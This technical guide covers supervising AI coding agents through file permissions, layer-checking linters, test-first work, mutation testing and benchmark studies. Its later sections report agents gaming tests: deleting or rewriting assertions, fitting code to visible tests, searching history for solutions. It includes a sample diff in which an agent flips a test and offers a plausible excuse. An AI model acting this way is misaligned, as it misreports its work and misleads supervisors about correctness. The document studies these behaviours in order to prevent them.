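| Part of the project | What the agent may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| `service/`, `tests/service/` | read, edit and run | human approval before the merge |
| `storage/`, `rules/` and their tests | read and run | file permissions |
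| Contracts and context file | read | file permissions |
| Layer checks, hooks and build settings | read and run | file permissions |
| `page/` | nothing yet | diff check |
| The guest house's real bookings | nothing | no password for the real database |

The layer checks and hooks need protection because an agent that can edit a check can also disable it. The real bookings are on the list because restricting file edits doesn't protect a database that the agent can reach over the network. Developers can easily leave access open by accident. Dhuri's own setup left four companies' access keys where every agent could read them, and one run printed all four, though no agent used another company's key.

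Because the permissions enforce the limit, the prompt can be short. It needs only the task and instructions for when the agent reaches that limit: "Build the service in `service/` from its contract. If another folder needs a change, do not work around it. Stop and report the file, the line of the contract and an example that fails."

### Enforcing layer boundaries by machine

Limiting which files the agent may edit doesn't stop it from bypassing a layer. When the agent later builds the web page, it can edit only files in `page/` and still import storage directly, bypassing the service and its checks. The diff check passes because no protected file has changed.

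An import rule catches forbidden imports between layers. A program collects the import statements from the source files and builds a graph with an arrow from each file to every file it uses. It then checks the arrows against the specification's table of layers and treats any arrow between layers that the table does not permit as an error.

The rules layer is allowed to read from storage but not save to it, and a graph of imports can't distinguish the two because both require importing storage. The supervisor can split storage into a module for reading and one for writing, and allow the rules layer to import only the first. The page could also bypass storage by opening the database directly, so the checks should forbid the database library everywhere outside `storage/`.

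A linter can run these checks, and its error messages can include the repair:

```
page/form.py, line 12: page imports storage.
The page may use only the service. Call service.request_stay instead.
If the service lacks something the page needs, stop and report it.
Do not copy storage code into the page.
```

A human programmer might need only the first line of the message. The harness adds the whole message to the agent's prompt, so the agent receives the instruction just after breaking the rule. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls this "a positive kind of prompt injection", after the attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. Böckeler also recommends structural tests, which check how a program is put together instead of what it does. A hook can run them before each commit with a tool such as ArchUnit,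 and the build can repeat them on a machine the agent doesn't control.

Such checks can also come from the context file. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to turn written rules into code. Some of the checks block forbidden commands, and others search the source for forbidden patterns or compare the import graph with the permitted layers. For rules that need judgement, such as whether one component is misusing another's data, a model reviews the change, and the tool issues a warning instead of blocking it. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints under ContextCov, compared with 67.0% with the rules only in the prompt and 50.3% when a language model's reflections served as feedback. Sharma reports that the checks did not make the code less correct.

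A person should read generated checks before they block anything. More than a quarter of the scripts that Voria and colleagues inspected were wrong, although those scripts came from a smaller model than the one Sharma used. The booking program has only four permitted arrows, so a supervisor can write the import rule by hand. The supervisor can then test the rule by adding a forbidden import and seeing whether the check rejects it.

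None of this finds the bug in the overlap rule, because a function that compares dates with "before or on" imports the same files as one that uses "before". According to Böckeler, automatic checks reliably catch structural problems, such as duplicate code and architectural drift, but not misdiagnosed faults or misunderstood instructions.

### OpenAI's layered project

*Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the best-known project of this kind, an internal OpenAI product. A team began building it in late August 2025, using Codex to write all the code. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, and three engineers, later seven, had merged roughly 1,500 changes. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

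Each business area of the product has the same layers in a fixed order: Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime, UI. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Functions that every layer needs, such as logging in users or recording errors, enter through a single interface called Providers. Custom linters and structural tests enforce the order, and the linters' messages include instructions for fixing violations. Other rules cover naming, logging and file size. Within these limits, the agents have a good deal of freedom. For example, they must check the form of data entering a layer, but may choose which library to use.

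Lopopolo says teams usually postpone such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but agents need it early. Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including bad ones. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up the results. It later gave much of this work to agents that regularly check for departures from written principles.

The project had strict rules about structure, but few gates blocked a change from being merged, and no person had to review it. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes faster than people can read them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where changes arrive slowly. Codex also wrote the linters and the build settings, so although these checks guarded the architecture against careless changes, Codex may have been able to alter them.

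This is a company's description of its own product, and it has no defect counts or comparison with a project that lacked the layers. In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (Böckeler, 2026), published six days later, Böckeler notes that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her main objection is that all the measures concern internal quality and maintainability, while "verification of functionality and behaviour" is missing. She also wants concrete examples of the rules, and doubts that the method would suit older programs, where new checks might produce more alerts than anyone could handle.

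The objection about behaviour is a little too strong, because Lopopolo describes agents that reproduce a bug in the running product and confirm the fix in a browser. But the account gives no figures for how often this worked. It is good evidence that a small team can keep machine-checked layers in a large program written by agents, and weak evidence that the program does what its users need.

### When the correct fix is outside the permitted files

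Tight limits can keep the agent from fixing a bug at its source, as the booking bug shows. Suppose the supervisor accepted the rules layer when it still contained "before or on", because nobody had tested a same-day changeover. The agent now builds the service and tests a stay from the 5th to the 7th after one from the 3rd to the 5th. `can_book` should return yes, but it returns no. The correct repair is to delete the equals sign from each of two comparisons in `rules/`, where the agent has no write access.

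The agent can still make its test pass by having the service add a day to the arrival date before calling `can_book`. The request then becomes the 6th to the 7th, and the faulty rule accepts it. But a one-night stay from the 5th to the 6th becomes the 6th to the 6th, and the guest gets an `InvalidStay` error. If someone later corrected the rule, it would accept stays that clash, as with the web page that sent false departure dates.

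Every line of this workaround is in `service/`, so the permissions and the diff check allow it. The limit made the workaround more likely by ruling out the simple repair, so the prompt needs to tell the agent to stop and report. Dhuri's trial gives some reason to expect agents to do so. When the service refused a request, the agent stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs, although in one of those 44 it first tried the forbidden route. In a different situation, OpenCode sent seven requests to a destructive command, and the gate blocked them all. A refusal from a web service also differs from a failing test, which an agent may treat as a problem to solve within the files it may edit.

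After a report, the supervisor checks the example against the contract. If the rule is wrong, the supervisor opens a separate task with `rules/` writable and `service/` read-only, and the agent repairs the comparison before work on the service resumes. This interrupts the work and takes a second session and some of the supervisor's time. But a change to the rules affects every layer above them and is easier to review by itself than inside a large diff for the service, so the separate task is worthwhile even for a two-character repair, when it will feel excessive.

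Some changes have to cross layers. For example, the guest house program can't start recording the number of guests without changes to storage, the service and the page. The supervisor can update the contracts first and then open the layers one at a time from the bottom, or open all three together and rely on the tests and the import rule. Opening them together is quicker and may be reasonable while the program has no users. Once guests depend on the program, a wrong edit is no longer easy to correct, and Lopopolo's argument for few gates is much weaker.

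A supervisor should also count the exceptions. If the agent needs to edit the same file outside its folder every week, the file probably should be in the permitted set, or the boundary between the two layers is in the wrong place.

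## Writing tests that catch faults and choosing which to run

Permissions and import rules control where an agent writes, but they can't show whether `can_book` gives the right answer on a changeover day. That takes a test that fails when the answer is wrong. Agents write plenty of tests, but many pass whether or not the code works.

### Writing the test before the code

Test-driven development reverses the usual order of work. The programmer turns one line of the specification into a test, runs it, watches it fail, and only then writes the code that makes it pass. For the changeover day, the contract supplies both the input and the answer (`march(3)` stands for 3 March):

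```
def test_guest_may_arrive_on_a_departure_day():
    storage.save(room=1, arrival=march(3), departure=march(5))
    assert can_book(1, march(5), march(7)) == "yes"
```

The test has to fail for the expected reason. On the first run, `can_book` doesn't exist yet, so Python stops with an error about the missing name. A test with the wrong dates would stop in the same way, so this failure doesn't show that the test is right. The agent should first write a stub, an empty version of the function that always returns "no". The test then fails because it got "no" where the contract requires "yes".

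The test for the 4th to the 6th requires "no", and it passes by luck on a stub that always answers "no", so it also needs to be run on a stub that always answers "yes". The contract has seven acceptance examples. The five that require a yes or no should each fail on one of the two stubs, and the two that require an error should fail on both. Agents seldom confirm that a new test fails before they write the code to make it pass, so the prompt should ask for the output of the failing run.

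Writing tests before code is a practice that predates coding agents. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of four teams at IBM and Microsoft in which the practice cut defect density by up to 90% and lengthened development by up to 35%. It also cites a study of 24 professional engineers in which the test-first group's programs did 18% better on independent tests and took 16% longer to write. With an agent, the extra writing takes little effort, but somebody still has to read the tests.

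### A weak test for the same day

An agent might instead produce this:

```
def test_changeover_day():
    storage.save(room=1, arrival=march(3), departure=march(5))
    answer = can_book(1, march(5), march(7))
    assert answer in ("yes", "no")
```

The weak test has the right name and dates, and it runs exactly the same lines of the program as the strong one. Both therefore get the same result in a coverage report, which counts the lines that run during the tests. But with "before or on" in the rule, `can_book` returns "no" and the weak test passes.

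An agent can easily write a test that accepts a fault by accident. It runs the finished program, sees "no", and puts `assert answer == "no"` into the test. The test then records what the code does instead of what it should do. If the rule that produced "no" is wrong, the test will pass until somebody fixes the rule, and then fail. Language models are known to write tests this way. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the expected answers that models wrote often matched the program's actual behaviour, and fewer than half were correct.

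### Mutation testing

Mutation testing can measure the difference between the two tests. A tool makes a copy of the code with one small fault, such as a reversed comparison, and runs the tests on it. This copy, called a mutant, is "killed" if at least one test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) names two Python tools for this, mutmut and cosmic-ray, and describes the technique as especially important when one agent writes both the code and its tests.

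These are five mutants of the clash rule (*a* < *d′* and *a′* < *d*), tried against three sets of tests, with a booking from the 3rd to the 5th in storage:

| Change to the rule | Weak test alone | Exact tests for 4th–6th and 6th–8th | Those two, plus 5th–7th and 1st–3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| First < becomes ≤ | survives | survives | killed by 5th–7th |
| Second < becomes ≤ | survives | survives | killed by 1st–3rd |
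| Second comparison deleted | survives | survives | killed by 1st–3rd |
| "and" becomes "or" | survives | killed | killed |
| First < becomes > | survives | killed | killed |
| Mutation score | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All three sets run the line that contains the rule, so coverage can't distinguish them. The third mutant is worse than the original bug because it rejects every stay that begins before an existing booking ends. One reservation in late December would block every earlier date that year, and two sensible-looking tests would still pass.

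Each surviving mutant needs to be read, because mutants survive for different reasons. The tool in *MuMuTestUp* (2026) separates mutants on lines that no test runs, which call for new tests, from survivors on lines that tests do run. It treats the second kind as a sign of weak assertions (the statements that compare the result with the expected one). The booking table shows another cause, since its assertions for the 4th to the 6th and the 6th to the 8th are exact but the set lacks an input on the boundary. Some survivors need no test, because the change doesn't affect the result. For example, if `can_book` stops searching at the first clash, a mutant that keeps searching gives the same answers more slowly. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant, and no test of the answers can kill it.

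A model can write the tests that kill surviving mutants. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes two earlier systems that work this way. MuTAP prompts a model with the surviving mutants and repeats until its tests have killed them all. In Meta's ACH, one agent creates faults, another looks for equivalent mutants, and a third writes tests.

If the code already has the bug, changing ≤ to < produces a mutant with the correct rule. An agent told to kill that mutant would write a test that requires the wrong answer, "no", for the 5th to the 7th. If the system also discards new tests that fail on the current code, as a guard against wrong tests, it would reject the one test that would have exposed the bug. Mutation testing measures whether tests can distinguish the current code from altered copies, not whether the current code is right. To test that, the expected answers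 have to come from the contract.

### Who should write the tests

The agent that has just written the code is the most convenient choice to write its tests, but probably the worst. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models solve short programming tasks and kept one faulty solution per task, choosing faults that were hard to find. When the models then wrote tests for these tasks, tests written after the faulty code detected the fault in about 14% of cases, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

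The gain came from hiding the code. A model that has read "before or on" in the code is more likely to accept it as the rule, and a fresh session that gets only the contract avoids this. But 25% is still low, partly because the chosen faults were hard. The models were also small or mid-sized, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A fresh session can also misread an ambiguous contract the same way the first one did.

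A person writing tests can ask the owner what the program should do, which gives those tests a different source of authority. TDFlow is the best-known comparison of human-written and model-generated tests, though its models are from 2025. In this repair system, one sub-agent proposes a patch, others investigate each failing test, and the first tries again. None of them may change the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked were solvable, the system with GPT-5 resolved 94.3% when given human-written tests. When Claude 4 Sonnet generated the tests, it resolved 68.0%, at about four times the cost per task.

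That gap overstates the value of having a human write the tests, because in the first condition the system could see the same tests that decided whether a task counted as resolved. A more informative result is that the system resolved 93.3% of the tasks where every generated test was a true fail-to-pass test for the developers' own fix. These may have been the easier tasks, but Han and colleagues have good grounds for saying that a test's validity matters more than who wrote it. The rigid rule against changing tests also prevented the system from correcting a wrong test later.

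None of these experiments compared a person, the coding session and a fresh session on the same tasks, but together they suggest a way to divide the work for the booking rules. The person writes the acceptance table, with its seven expected results. A session that has the contract but can't see `rules/` turns the table into test code and may propose further examples. The person then reads the assertions, which takes a few minutes for a layer of this size.

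### How strong agents' tests are

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on whole programs. Agents received specifications, with a median length of about 5,600 words, for 165 open-source applications and had to write a full test suite for each. The researchers then ran each suite on a correct version of the application and on an average of 74 mutants, each breaking one requirement.

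| Model | Tests that pass on the correct program | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

Nearly all of the best models' tests were correct, but the suites still missed almost half of the faults or more. Programs that Opus 5 and Astra wrote from the same documents passed about 92% of the reference tests, so the agents had understood the specifications. Access to a working copy of the application didn't raise the scores, but more reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 31.3% to 46.5%, at about five times the cost.

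The suites often lacked a combination of inputs. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignored the second. Sol's test supplied only one path, so it passed. An agent can easily make the same mistake with the overlap rule by testing one changeover day and forgetting the other.

The standard is severe because the reference suite kills every mutant by construction. A coding agent built that suite from the projects' own tests, so the figures do not compare agents with people. In studies that do make that comparison, agents perform well. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, found that three popular agents far exceeded human-written suites on coverage, although much of the lead came from writing more tests, and the quality of their tests fell sharply in larger projects. *The Quality of Claude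 AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing Claude's tests with the Django and pandas suites. Both results are compatible with Egashira's because ordinary human suites also miss many faults, so an agent can match the average project without writing a suite good enough to replace reading the code.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) examined the narrower job of adding tests for one specified behaviour to a real project. Each of the 90 tasks had a crude mutation check, which replaced the code under test with a stub that did nothing. The new tests had to pass on the real code and fail on the stub. A language model also judged whether they covered the required cases. The best configuration, GPT-5.4 in Codex, succeeded in 44% of attempts.

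Among the failures on the mutation check, Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found "comprehensive tests but with weak assertions". In one task, the agent had to test a function that processes incoming mail, and the stub version only returned 0. GPT-5.4 chose a scenario in which all messages had already been seen. It checked that the result was 0, that the program had made no calls to the mail server and that both messages were still there. A function that does nothing would pass all three checks. The reference solution used unread messages, which the function should mark as read, so the stub failed.

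Agents also tended to test what a function should do but to omit tests for what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. For the booking service, such an agent would check that an accepted stay appears in storage but not that a refused one is absent.

SWE Atlas found that better models wrote fewer and more precise tests, while Egashira and colleagues found that larger suites killed more mutants. These results probably differ because the studies differed in scope. One behaviour needs a few well-chosen tests, but an application with hundreds of requirements needs hundreds, however good each one is. The number of tests an agent reports is therefore a poor measure of quality.

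### Tests that replace the layer below

A mock stands in for a real component in a test. Mocks keep tests fast and repeatable, and some situations are hard to test without one. For example, a test that checks that `can_book` raises `StorageUnavailable` needs a storage layer that fails on command.

Mocks can also hide the booking bug, because a test that mocks `can_book` checks the service without running the real rules. Suppose the agent's mock always returns "yes". The test requests a stay from the 5th to the 7th, the service saves it, and the test passes. In the running program, the real rules layer wrongly rejects the same request.

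Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, measured how often this kind of stand-in appears. They examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories, of which 48,563 named a coding agent as author or co-author. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They counted a commit as adding mocks if it introduced a name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and a manual check confirmed 94 of 100 such commits.

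The study does not show that the additional mocks were unnecessary, and agents may have worked on code that needs more of them. Some of the "other" commits probably contain unlabelled agent code. Hora and Robbes write only that the pattern may reflect overuse, and they recommend putting rules about mocks into the context file.

In a layered project, the supervisor can tell the agent to test against the real layers below and to use a mock only to produce an error that those layers can't produce on demand. The real layers are available because the supervisor has accepted them before the agent starts on the next. A written rule may not be enough, as Voria and colleagues found that agents complied with testing instructions in only about half of the relevant commits. A linter can enforce the rule by rejecting any import of the mocking library in `tests/service/`, except in one file reserved for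 error cases.

### Checks that never ran

A test can also pass because it doesn't run. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks on its configuration and behaviour. The program that ran the checks read each one's code from a particular field of a settings file. For 67 of the checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so for months the program ran an empty piece of code, got no error and reported a pass.

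Wu found out through a routine the project calls sabotage validation. Whoever adds a check must cause the fault it should detect, confirm that the check fails, and then undo the fault. When one new check did not fail, the search for the reason led to the other 67. The same routine exposed checks that searched the project's files for a piece of text and found it in their own source code. This account covers one system and comes from the person who runs it, with an AI model as co-developer and drafter. It doesn't show how common such checks are, but the mechanism is ordinary enough to expect elsewhere.

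Pytest, a common tool for running Python tests, looks for files whose names begin with `test_` or end with `_test.py`. If the agent saves the changeover tests as `changeover_tests.py`, pytest skips the file, runs the others and reports success. Checking that the new tests fail before writing the code would have caught this, provided the agent ran the whole suite rather than just that file by name. For tests that already exist, the supervisor can change "before" to "before or on" in a scratch copy of the project and run the command the gate uses. If the run still passes, the changeover tests are not catching this fault.

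### Choosing the tests at risk

Running every test after every edit is safest, and for the booking program it takes seconds. In a large project it can take too long, so an agent may run only the tests near the file it changed and miss a failure elsewhere. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) built a tool that picks out the tests an edit puts at risk.

First the tool reads the Python source files and builds a graph. Its nodes are files, functions, classes and tests, and its links record which function calls which, which file imports which, and which test belongs to which code. To connect tests with code, it uses naming conventions (`test_foo.py` tests `foo.py`) and the position of files in the folders. Given a changed file, it then scores each connected test by the kind of connection:

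score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

| Connection to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test exercises it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | high |
| The test depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 | medium |
| The test reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 | medium |
| The test only imports the file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | low |

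A test connected in several ways keeps its highest score, and the list stops at 50 tests by default. The researchers set the constants by judgement and adjusted them by trial. The tool writes a plain text file that lists the tests for each source file. After fixing the bug, the agent searches the text file for the names of the files it changed, runs the tests listed for those files, and repairs whatever fails.

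In a layered program, the table of layers already shows roughly which tests a change can affect. A change to the booking rules can affect the rules, the service and the page, but not storage, because storage may not call anything above it. The agent can run the tests for the changed layer and the layers above it while it works, and the gate can run all the tests before the merge.

### What the test map changed

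Alonso and colleagues tested the tool on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model in a compressed form that runs on consumer hardware. One group of runs had an ordinary prompt, a second had instructions to write tests first, and a third had both those instructions and the map.

| | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
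| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Earlier tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
| Share of earlier tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one | 26 (30%) | 25 (33%) | 25 (34%) |

About a third of the patches in every group broke at least one test, although the map seems to cut regressions by 70% and test-first instructions alone seem to increase them. Those changes are in the total number of broken tests, and a few patches broke hundreds each. With the ordinary prompt, three patches broke every earlier test for their tasks, and two of them account for 402 of the 562 failures. With test-first instructions, five patches did so, and four of them account for 683 of the 799 failures.

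Those six large failures occurred on five tasks. If these tasks are excluded from all three groups, the share of broken tests is about 1.8% for the ordinary prompt, 1.6% for test-first instructions and 1.7% for the map. Nearly the whole difference therefore comes from these five tasks, and the map group produced no patch on four of them. On the fifth, the group with the ordinary prompt broke all 322 tests, the map group broke 12, and the group with instructions alone broke 4.

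Avoiding a patch that breaks 322 tests has some value, even if the agent avoids it by producing no patch at all. But such a patch is also the easiest to catch, since almost any test from the project would reveal it. The figures give little support to Alonso and colleagues' suggestion that the agent held back when the map showed a high risk, because it produced no patch in 26 runs with the map and in 25 with the instructions alone.

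The researchers give two reasons why the instructions did badly. The longer prompt left a small model less room for the project's code, and agents told to write tests first attempted larger changes to more files. Both are plausible, but the difference rests on so few patches that it could also be due to chance. The study has no significance tests, and the researchers warn that larger models may behave differently. In a second trial, with 25 tasks, another small model and another harness, the map raised the number of resolved tasks from 6 to 8, and neither group broke any existing tests.

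### Test-first work on web applications

Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, got much better results from testing during development. Their agents built 20 web applications from written requirements, and every agent received the acceptance tests as text before it began. The baseline agent was given no way to run them. In the other conditions, a second model operated the finished pages in a browser, judged whether each test passed, and reported failures for repair. Depending on the condition, the agent worked through one feature at a time, built the whole application before testing it, or decided for itself when to test.

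The table gives average scores on the final tests, in per cent, for a minimal harness:

| Model (and tester) | Baseline | One feature at a time | Whole application | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 (itself) | 67.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| MiniMax M3 (itself) | 65.1 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (itself) | 75.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5 (Sonnet 4.6) | 75.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

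Every arrangement beat its baseline with Sonnet and MiniMax. When Qwen3.5 judged its own work, two of the three arrangements fell below the baseline. Replacing only the tester restored the gains, though just one of the three gains was significant at the 5% level.

The Qwen tester often reported its own mistakes as application faults. It tried to click on something using an invalid description, and when nothing happened, it reported a failure. In one case the same error used up all five rounds of repair. The coding agent then "repaired" parts that already worked. Of the features that had passed, 47.6% later failed, compared with 14.7% with the Sonnet tester.

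In a separate check on small programs with known faults, the researchers' testing agent caught every broken version but rejected correct ones in 5 of 20 trials. Liang and colleagues' results with Qwen3.5 show that such false alarms are not always safe, although their paper calls them "conservative but safe". A supervisor who uses a model to test the booking page should have it repeat a failed step, or show a screenshot, before the agent changes anything. The rules layer doesn't need a model as judge, because a test can compare `can_book`'s answer exactly with the contract.

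The gains may be somewhat inflated because the tests in the repair loop came from the same human-written list as the final tests, and because the final judge, Sonnet 4.6, had also been the tester in some conditions.

Several differences could reconcile this study with TDAD. The web agents started from scratch, so at first they had no existing behaviour to break, whereas TDAD measured damage to mature projects. The web agents also received human-written tests and reports of which ones failed, while TDAD's middle group received only advice on how to work. Model size may matter too. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), asking three models to formulate tests before coding gave better results than the other prompting methods tested, so a test-first prompt isn't harmful in itself, at least on short tasks with no older code around them. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. TDAD's figure of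 9.94% also rests on few patches, so the conflict may be smaller than it appears from the headline numbers.

Both studies support giving the agent specific tests and their results rather than telling it to follow a procedure. For the booking rules, the supervisor can replace "use test-driven development" with the path to the seven acceptance tests, the command that runs them, and a request for the test output from before and after the change.

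## Keeping earlier tests from being changed

The seven acceptance tests for the booking rules are useful only as long as they check what the contract requires. An agent can make a failing test pass by fixing the code or by changing the test, and the output is "7 passed" in both cases.

### How a failing test can pass without a repair

The agent can delete a test, skip it, change its expected answer, loosen the comparison or alter the stored data that the test starts from. It can also leave the test alone and fit the code to it, so that `can_book`, for example, gives the required answer for the dates in the test but the wrong answer for other dates. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls changes to tests or their data "test-oracle tampering" and code fitted to the tests "visible-test overfitting".

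Suppose the agent has written the booking rules with "before or on", and both changeover tests fail. It proposes this change to the first, and a matching one to the second:

```
 def test_guest_may_arrive_on_a_departure_day():
     storage.save(room=1, arrival=march(3), departure=march(5))
-    assert can_book(1, march(5), march(7)) == "yes"
+    # The first guest still has room 1 on 5 March.
+    assert can_book(1, march(5), march(7)) == "no"
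```

The agent explains in its message that two tests expected a room to be free on a date when another guest still has it, that it has corrected them, and that all seven tests pass. The reason is plausible, because the first guest does have the room on the morning of the 5th. A supervisor who reads only the diff might approve the change. But the contract allows a guest to arrive on the day another leaves, and the test's name now contradicts its last line. If the supervisor accepts the change, anyone who later corrects the rule will see a test fail and may put the bug back.

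### ImpossibleBench

On an ordinary task it is hard to tell a shortcut from a real solution, because both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter existing tests to contradict the written task. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, for example from a correct 2 to an incorrect 3. The "conflicting" version adds an assertion that demands a second, incompatible result. The agents were told to follow the written specification, so every pass meant that the agent had violated it, and the ideal score is zero.

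The 349 larger tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and another 103 were hard, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench. For the larger tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the developers' own fix or with no change. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures.

These are the rates on the larger tasks with one changed value:

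| Model | Passed by a shortcut | Usual shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | code fitted to the test |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% | edited test |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | edited test |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | edited test |
| o3 | 39% | code fitted to the test |

With conflicting assertions, GPT-5 took shortcuts on 54% of tasks, Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. The models took shortcuts much less often on the self-contained problems, and GPT-5 did so on only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Among the larger tasks, the models took shortcuts more often on those that were easy in their original form.

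All these rates come from runs with strict instructions. Zhong and colleagues also varied the wording, the agents' access to the tests and the options open to them when they got stuck:

| Change | Tasks | Effect on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording | self-contained | GPT-5 from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% |
| Stricter wording | larger, conflicting | GPT-5 from 66% to 54%, Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
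| Read-only tests | larger | no test edits, but code fitted to the tests remained |
| Hidden tests | larger | close to zero, but agents solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Permission to stop and report | larger, conflicting | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, much less effect on Opus 4.1 |

On the self-contained problems, even the loosest instructions included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". The strictest also told the agent to look for tests that contradicted the specification, stop if it found any, and explain the fault. Another measure let the agent stop by submitting a fixed phrase, which ended the session immediately. This option reduced performance only slightly on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only helped most with Opus 4.1, which had mainly been editing them.

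Allowing several submissions raised the models' average success rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their average rate of shortcuts on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

The researchers also had two Claude models review the records of sessions that had passed the tests by a shortcut. The reviewers recognised 86 to 89% of these on the self-contained problems but only 42 to 65% on the larger tasks. In one case, the task was to stop a program using outdated setting names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. Opus 4.1 wrote code to match the test and justified it as backward compatibility, and the reviewing model accepted this. The changed booking test has a similar excuse, and a reviewer needs the contract to see that the excuse is wrong.

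These results are a year old, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The rates also don't measure deception. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent faced with inconsistent tests may repair the test and say so. *ImpossibleBench* counts that as a shortcut because the agent edited a file it was not supposed to touch, but the supervisor still learns about the conflict.

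### Newer models with contradictory tests

The closest recent counterpart is *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* by Ozer and Nti (2026). They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In the prompt, they told the model to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model attempted every task six times, under different combinations of pressure and a notice that a human auditor would review its changes.

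| Model | Shortcuts in 120 attempts | By editing the test file | Conflict clearly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts only the attempts with a shortcut. The two Claude models left the contradictory test failing and reported it in 238 of their 240 attempts. Ozer and Nti added Kimi and Gemini after the planned part of the study, so they treat those two rows as exploratory.

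Of the 467 shortcuts, only 27 involved an edited test. In the other 440, the agent changed its own code to satisfy the wrong test, so locking the test file would not have prevented those. The auditor notice reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 97% to 75% and Kimi's from 95% to 43%, but had no clear effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. The planned statistical test of its overall effect was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

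Adding one instruction worked far better. The agent was to follow the specification over any test that contradicted it, leave that test failing, and explain the conflict. In 280 further attempts, none of the seven models took a shortcut. The original prompt had set two incompatible conditions for success without ranking them, so much of the problem lay there.

The same sentence may be less effective in a real project, because the test tasks were tiny and the sentence described exactly the kind of conflict the researchers had planted. In *ImpossibleBench*, strict wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's shortcuts on self-contained problems but left them common on larger tasks. General appeals seem weaker still. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work to their tasks, the reminders often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash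 did worse with one of them.

The software tasks in *CheatBench* test a different kind of cheating, which is looking for the developers' solution in the project's history. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never did this, while Kimi K3 did on 53% of tasks. But GPT-6 Sol cheated in at least 82% of episodes in seven of the other nine categories, such as mathematical research and board games, so avoiding one kind of shortcut is weak evidence that an agent will avoid another.

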